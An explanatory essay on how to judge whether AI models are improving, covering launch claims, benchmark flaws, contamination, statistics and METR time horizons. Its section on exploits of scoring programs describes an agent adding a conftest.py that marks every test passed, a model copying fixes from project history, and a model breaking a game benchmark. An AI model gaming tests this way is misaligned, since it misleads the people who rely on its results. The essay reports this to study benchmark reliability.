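# Are AI systems getting better, and how can progress be judged when people disagree about how much it matters?

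## What does it mean to ask whether AI is getting better?

A language model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, and that produces text, code or actions in response to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and when people argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is getting better, they mostly mean these programs. Companies replace them quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic released a new model on the 9th, OpenAI on the 17th and Google DeepMind on the 18th. Google's model was its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a report from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their makers. All three models beat their predecessors on published tests. Informed people still disagree about whether such models are really improving, and those who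 think they are disagree about how much it matters.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. At the start of December 2026 the frontier models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, in that order on Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, ahead of a group that included Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. (Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards, for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.)

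Rankings like this one are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, consists of programming tasks, and the score depends on whether the model's code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project.

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that have tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take many steps towards a goal. The programmer Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, describes an agent more briefly as a model with tools, running in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the model picks again.

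A model's results can depend heavily on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even in harnesses that gave them extra help. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished the game from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. Comparing only how far each model got would miss part of the improvement, because the later model also needed less help. Harnesses also complicate rankings of coding agents. Artificial Analysis gave 59 points to Gemini 4 Neon in Google's harness and 58 to Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's, a gap that could easily come from the harnesses.

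### How a company presents a new model

The launch of Claude Fable 5.2 is a fairly typical one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with feats from testing before the release, among them three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch and two open problems about black holes that they solved. The rest of the case consists of scores, a price and praise from customers. These are some of the scores from the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

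| Benchmark | Kind of task | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | 32.4% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Knowledge work | 17.9% | 41.3% | 20.8% | no score |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions from many disciplines | 65.6% | 74.2% | 57.2% | no score |

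In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counts one of the two new Claude models in the lead on 13 of the full table's 15 lines. This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because Anthropic chose the tests. Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the lines, and three of those list only Anthropic's models. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 ran at the "xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at "medium" (effort settings control how much work a model puts in before it finishes). Eight days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, the version in the table, with GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 is more reliable, since one company ran both and used the same effort setting for both on FrontierCode. Fable 5.2 is ahead on every line where both appear.

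Even a single benchmark can rank two models differently depending on how it is scored. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, has two scoring methods. One checks each piece of work against written requirements, and Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2%. The other compares pieces of work head to head and turns the results into an Elo rating, the system used in chess. Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on that rating, 1,800 to 1,785.

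AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic cut its price from $10 to $8 per million tokens that the model reads, and from $50 to $40 per million that it writes. But customers care about the cost of a finished job, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Opus 5.5 has half the token price of Fable 5.2, yet Franzen found in Anthropic's technical documentation that Opus at its maximum setting averaged $12.82 per FrontierCode task, while Fable at "high" got nearly the same score for $6.72. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down.

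The testimonials are the least informative part. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had let the team finish, in a few days, projects they had been working on for weeks with other models. This may well be true, and the testimonials are evidence that some customers gained a lot. But Anthropic selected them, so readers can't tell from them how many customers noticed no improvement.

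### A dispute that keeps coming back

Goedecke observes that each new model release restarts the argument over whether progress has stalled. The best-known doubter is Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who by Goedecke's count has claimed to find proof that progress has hit a wall in GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Other doubters have no public position to defend. In the spring of 2025, the co-founder of a start-up that used language models to find security holes in software wrote that almost none of the models released since the previous summer had made a noticeable difference to the product. In March 2026, the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argued from one set of measurements that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, but acknowledged in a postscript that nobody had yet made the same measurements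 on the newest models.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, people with early access complained that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments early and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. One tester reportedly spent days on improvements to a project that left it performing worse than before. Early testers also praised Astra for spotting problems that other models had missed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had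 probably missed the changes. If so, part of the disagreement was about two different versions of the same product.

First impressions of a new model can be wrong. Goedecke recalls that the mood was very negative when GPT-5 came out in 2025, but three months later a version of it had become his first choice for programming. That is one programmer's experience, but the feeling that models have stopped improving can also mislead people more generally, because they may not notice improvement in a system that already outperforms them. Goedecke, who says he is not a particularly good chess player, would lose both to a chess program from the early 1980s and to a modern one with about double its rating. Without ratings, it would seem to him that chess programs had stopped improving around the time they began to beat him.

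The comparison doesn't show that language models have kept improving, only that we would expect people's impressions to plateau whether or not the models had. It also applies less well when users can check the answer. A programmer, for example, can often test whether a fix worked without being better at programming than the model that wrote it.

### Level, rate and significance

People in these arguments often misunderstand each other because "is AI getting better?" can mean three different questions: whether some measured quantity has risen, how fast it is rising, and how much the rise matters for some decision. We call these level, rate and significance.

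An AI system's level is always its level at something in particular, on a particular measure. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, but its level at something else could be low. The start-up co-founder could therefore be right about finding security holes while the companies were right about their benchmarks. The measure also has to stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 62 on the firm's index of coding agents and Gemini 4 Carbon at 59. Three weeks later the same models, at the same effort settings, scored 58 and 55. The firm had most probably changed what goes into the index, since it's unlikely that both models had become worse at programming by exactly four points.

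A model's level differs so much from one ability to the next that it often helps to report them separately. A capability profile lists a model's levels on several abilities without averaging them. In Gemini 4 Carbon's October profile, the model had the top score on four of the nine tests behind Artificial Analysis' main index, but it scored below Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase.

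Calculating a rate of improvement requires two levels of performance, the time between them and a choice of units, and the units can change the answer. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the FrontierCode score rose by 16.7 percentage points and the OSWorld score by 5.8, so programming seems to have improved almost three times as much as operating a computer. But the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about a quarter on FrontierCode, from 67.6 points to 50.9, and by about a third on OSWorld, from 16.5 to 10.7. By this measure, operating a computer improved more. Both measures are valid, though someone who has to fix an agent's mistakes would probably prefer the second.

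When arguing about progress, people tend to forget that a quantity's level can keep rising while its rate of increase falls. Evidence that progress has slowed is therefore not evidence that it has stopped.

How much an improvement matters depends on who is deciding what, which can't be learned from a benchmark. For example, a girl might swim 10 metres in March and 40 metres in September. Her father and grandmother agree about the distances and about how quickly she is learning. Her father thinks this is a big change, because the next class at the pool takes children who can swim 25 metres. Her grandmother, who lives beside a lake, thinks it changes nothing, because she still wouldn't leave the girl alone by the water. Measuring the girl's swimming more exactly would not resolve their disagreement, but they could quickly settle it by saying what each of them has to decide.

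The same goes for language models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting scores 65 on the company's main index, costs $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes. Gemini 4 Neon scores 61, costs $6.44 and takes 21 minutes. The extra four points may be worth four times the money to a laboratory stuck on a hard problem, but almost certainly not to a firm with ten thousand routine documents to process. Anthropic itself advises customers to start with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

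Companies also make claims about how much progress matters, and some are much easier to assess than others. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the slogan quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. People draw that line in different places, so it's hard to say what would count against the slogan. Axios also reported a more definite claim: OpenAI had determined that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level in the company's safety rules, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company therefore slowed the release to add safety testing. In this case, the increase in ability affected a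 specific decision, under a rule that outsiders can read and criticise.

Many decisions about AI depend on what future models will be able to do, as well as on what today's models can do. Similarly, if the girl's grandmother has to decide this autumn whether to pay for a fence along the shore, how well the girl will swim next summer matters more than how well she swims now. The family may agree about every lesson so far and still disagree about how well she will swim by then. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to when AI will reach a transformative level, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Timelines are short if most of the probability falls within the next few years, and long if most of it lies decades away.

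## How much of the rise in test scores is real improvement?

Forecasts of future models often start from how quickly past scores rose, but scores can rise for reasons other than improved ability. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

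SWE-bench Verified, for a long time a standard programming benchmark, shows how a score comes about. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue that programmers reported and resolved in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A scoring program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, and the other checks that the change broke nothing else. The model gets the point only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks on which that happens. (Whether a human reviewer would accept the code is a separate question.)

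Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the prompt, harness and settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, examined how much these choices affect scores. The Decoder reported that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on the configuration, and that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points.

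### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because the tasks and their solutions come from public code that many AI companies train on. OpenAI, which created the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

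To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns. GPT-5 varied its approach to draw out anything the models had memorised. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the line numbers.

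This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not that seeing them raised their scores. Better evidence that it did comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from outside the task, namely that this parameter had probably been added in a particular version of the software.

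On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain the whole rise, since earlier models may have remembered the same fixes and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of them. But because memory could have added that many points, a six-point rise is nearly useless as evidence of better programming.

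### Tuning towards a known test

A company can also raise a score without training its model on the answers. It can train the model on tasks that resemble the test, adjust the prompt and harness, or try several settings and publish the best result. Outsiders can rarely prove that this happened, because they don't see the training data or the discarded attempts. These practices aren't always meant to mislead. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, are the highest each model reached at any effort setting. If the settings perform about equally well, the highest of several noisy scores will tend to be too high.

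ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments, shows most clearly how large the effect can be. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9% with a different harness. OpenAI said its harness changes two settings to better match real use and that these changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. If so, customers may benefit too, and it would be unfair to call the higher score fake. But about 37 points of that score depend on the harness, so it would be misleading to compare it with another model's score on the standard interface. Even 62.7% is several times what OpenAI reported for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

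Tuning can also produce real ability. A model that practises thousands of realistic programming tasks to do well on a programming test will probably get better at programming. The gain is real improvement to the extent that it also appears on tasks the company did not prepare for.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

The second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

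By this count, at least 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could have scored at most about 84%. The best models were at 81%, so progress on the benchmark could easily have slowed because few usable tasks were left, even if models were still getting better at programming. OpenAI recommended using another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

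Older tests with simpler formats also have errors, though fewer. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They found that 63 of 69 disputed questions had wrong answer keys, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is 1.2% of all the questions they ran, which hardly matters when models score 60% but matters a lot when comparing a model that scores 97% with one that scores 98%.

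Errors like these mostly push scores down. They can still create apparent progress, because scores jump when someone corrects the answer key and a model that has memorised a wrong key gets points for wrong answers. Some scoring programs are also too lenient. On WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, an agent asked how long a route would take answered "45 + 8 minutes" and got the point, although the right answer was 63 minutes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes this case and reports severe problems in 8 of 10 popular agent benchmarks.

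### Exploits of the scoring program

A more alarming claim in 2026 was that an agent could score 100% on some well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported an early version in April. The full study came out in May, and the claim holds up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an auditing program that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for weaknesses and write an exploit. They got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten popular agent benchmarks they tested.

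The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is nine lines long. The tests run in the same isolated environment as the model's code, and the scoring program accepts whatever results come out of it. Before running the tests, the scoring program restores the official test files but leaves any new files the model has added. The testing tool automatically loads a file called `conftest.py` if there is one, so a model can add a `conftest.py` that changes every result to "passed".

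The study shows that models could cheat in this way, but it doesn't show that published scores come from cheating. BenchJack looked for exploits because its makers told it to. Some models have done similar things on their own, however. IQuest-Coder-V1 was claimed to score 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues note that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's history. Without those, it would have scored about 61%. In October 2026, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch AI's own board game benchmark.

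This problem may get worse as models improve, since more capable models are presumably better at finding such shortcuts. Benchmark designers can fix much of it. After Wang and colleagues spent three rounds repairing WebArena and OSWorld and attacking them again, BenchJack could no longer find an exploit in either. SWE-bench Verified was still highly exploitable after a single round of repairs. The researchers blame designs that don't properly separate the agent from the scoring program, a flaw that small repairs can't fix.

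Most people who read a benchmark score have no way to check for any of this. Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that a batch later that month covered eight benchmarks. Epoch rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate what share of all benchmarks is sound, but a reader who assumes a benchmark is sound until someone finds a fault is probably too generous.

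### Sampling error

Even a flawless test has a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 70% of 200 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points.

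If a second model scores 74% on a test of the same size, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 4.5 points, larger than that of either score because both are uncertain. Two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points in nearly 40% of such comparisons. A 4-point lead starts to be decent evidence when the standard error of the gap is down to 2 points, which would take about 1,000 questions instead of 200.

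This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because models usually answer the same questions. A gap of 4 points on a 200-question test is 8 questions. If the better model got 8 questions right that the other got wrong, and the reverse never happened, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (two equally good models would split this unevenly less than 1% of the time). If the better model got 38 questions right that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 30, chance could easily explain the gap. Tables of scores give only the totals, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

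In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, standard errors were about 2.6 points. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch measured 84.8%, a gap of 1.6 points, which is too small to be evidence that Google exaggerated. *Measuring what matters*, a review of benchmarks from the Oxford Internet Institute, warns that without statistical tests, many claimed wins of one model over another could also be due to chance. But chance can't explain a score that climbs by tens of points over several generations of models.

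### Testing on fresh questions

A good way to separate real gains from apparent ones is to test models on questions that the company could not have trained on or prepared for. Suppose a company's models rise from 40% to 70% on a public test, but on fresh questions of equal difficulty the old model scores 38% and the new one 55%. The gain on fresh questions is 17 points, so 17 of the 30 points carry over and the other 13 appear only on the public test. More than half of the gain is real, even though the new model scores 15 points higher on the public test than on the fresh questions.

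These numbers also have sampling errors. If each test has 200 questions, the standard error is about 5 points for the real gain of 17 and about 7 points for the apparent inflation of 13. The new model is then almost certainly better, but the true inflation could be anywhere from roughly zero to 26 points.

It's hard to make fresh questions exactly as difficult as the old ones. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have learned about these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On that version, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra scored 39.0%.

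The new cases may have been harder, or memory may have helped a lot with the old ones. Either way, someone who expected Astra to succeed on every new vulnerability would be badly wrong. But the improvement from one model to the next was larger on the new cases (33.5 points against 21.5), partly because Astra had no room left to improve on the old ones. So contamination may have inflated the scores, but it doesn't account for the improvement between models.

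Epoch AI ran a similar check with a video game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old and the models know a lot about it, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's. This suggests that the models weren't relying only on what they had read about the original. It doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better, because, as Mantell and Stewart point out, the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

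### FrontierMath

The strongest evidence of real improvement probably comes from FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished. Its hardest group, Tier 4, has research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, or 97.6%.

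OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which may have inflated its models' scores. It had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, while Epoch held out the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done worse on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the held-out problems and 25% on the others. On the easier tiers, it scored 42% on the held-out problems and 52% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

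Leaked answers are an even less likely explanation for the later scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on Tier 4, and Anthropic did not have the problems because OpenAI's access is exclusive. Astra missed only one problem in the entire set, so it missed at most one of those that Epoch held out.

FrontierMath also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. The scores up to March 2026 therefore come from the faulty version of the test, while Astra's comes from a corrected one.

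Nearly all of the rise is real, even after allowing for the corrections. The best model of July 2025 scored 5% on the original 48 problems, which is two or three correct answers. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, it would still have solved only about a tenth of the roughly 30 sound ones. The corrections do seem to change the timing of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 problems, perhaps 60% of the sound ones, so the jump between March and September 2026 was probably smaller than the published scores suggest.

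A correct answer is also weaker evidence of ability than it may seem, because the scoring program checks only the final answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author hadn't known about and that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the paper was useful, and the rules allowed it, but the problem turned out to test something easier than Epoch had intended.

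### When a test runs out

Tier 4 is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Even a model twice as good as Astra at mathematics could solve at most one more problem. Saturation can therefore make progress seem to stop even if models are still improving.

GPQA Diamond reached this point earlier. In OpenAI's comparison from September 2026, six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a much harder test of command-line work, Gemini scored 19.1% and Claude scored 55.8%. Anyone who looked only at GPQA would conclude the two models were about equally capable.

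Reasoning benchmarks have usually consisted of text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts could produce in several hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this approach no longer works. Newer benchmarks have to give up at least one of these features, which makes them slower and more expensive to build. One option is to use problems that no human has solved.

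*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does this with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof line by line. This avoids several of the problems above. There is no full solution to memorise and no answer key to get wrong, and the checker runs separately from the model, on its own copy of the statement. The benchmark also counts failures, which companies tend to leave out when they announce that a model has solved a famous problem.

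Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Like a saturated test, a very hard one can also hide differences between models, so the four that scored zero could still differ a great deal in ability.

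## How long a task can AI complete, and how fast is that length growing?

Tests scored in percentages eventually stop showing progress because models get close to full marks. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure based on task length instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's graph of time horizons has become probably the best-known evidence on how fast AI is improving. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph often suggest or say outright that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The graph can't support that claim on its own.

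### How METR calculates a time horizon

In early 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Most tasks have about four attempts, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian,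 2026) points out that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs each agent on every task, typically six to eight times. Its staff check suspicious runs for cases where the agent got credit for a task without doing the work.

The next step is to relate success to task length. Human time turned out to be a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to each model's results:

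p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses h and b to make the model's actual results as likely as possible. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. The horizon at any other success rate q follows from the same curve:

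horizon at q = h / 2^(ln(q / (1 − q)) / b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. It would then have a 65% chance of completing a 5-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a 20-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 10 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 2 hours, because ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.6 is about 2.3. The same calculation for 99% success gives 7.7 halvings, or about 3 minutes. So someone who can discard failed attempts might reasonably give this model a day's work, while someone who needs nearly every attempt to succeed would have to stick to very short tasks.

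METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, but not at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, because even a perfect model would only just reach 99% if 1% of the tasks had faulty scoring.

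Extending the curve to a 99% success rate doesn't work well either. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at around 20 seconds, but that number depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

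The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 per year.

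The next version came out in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people 8 hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimates for recent years showed much faster growth. The table converts METR's doubling times to yearly growth:

| Estimate published | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
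|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Up to autumn 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one, using mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

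The suite soon ran out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6 a few weeks later was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because only failures on long tasks can rule out a longer horizon, and the suite had few long tasks. None was longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper end of the interval. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

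In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did less well where the work called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles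 roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year.

The human completion times for the longest of these tasks are estimates. When METR compared such estimates with measured times on the older suite, about 80% were within a factor of four. If the new estimates are equally rough, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless the estimators tend to err in the same direction. So "about a working week" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

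GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours fits the faster growth rates better than the original one. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of a little over 5 hours, and Astra followed about ten months later. A doubling every 7 months would have brought the horizon to about 14 hours by then, and a doubling every 3.6 months to about 36. The two models' horizons come from different sets of tasks, but the sets would have to differ a lot to explain the gap between 14 hours and 40.

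In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought these numbers were much too low. The November result is already close to 40 hours, so growth has been faster than Cotra expected in January, even though that forecast allowed for some acceleration.

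It's less clear whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026. The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024, but it lies inside the interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. The two estimates use different tasks, so they could easily differ even if the growth rate stayed the same.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued early in 2026 that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), and the post predicted that this source of extra growth would run out once such training took up a sizable fraction of their computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet, but growth could still slow in 2027. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential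 one, and METR says that because it has seen no sign of slowing, its data can't show where growth would level off.

### How much the estimates depend on METR's choices

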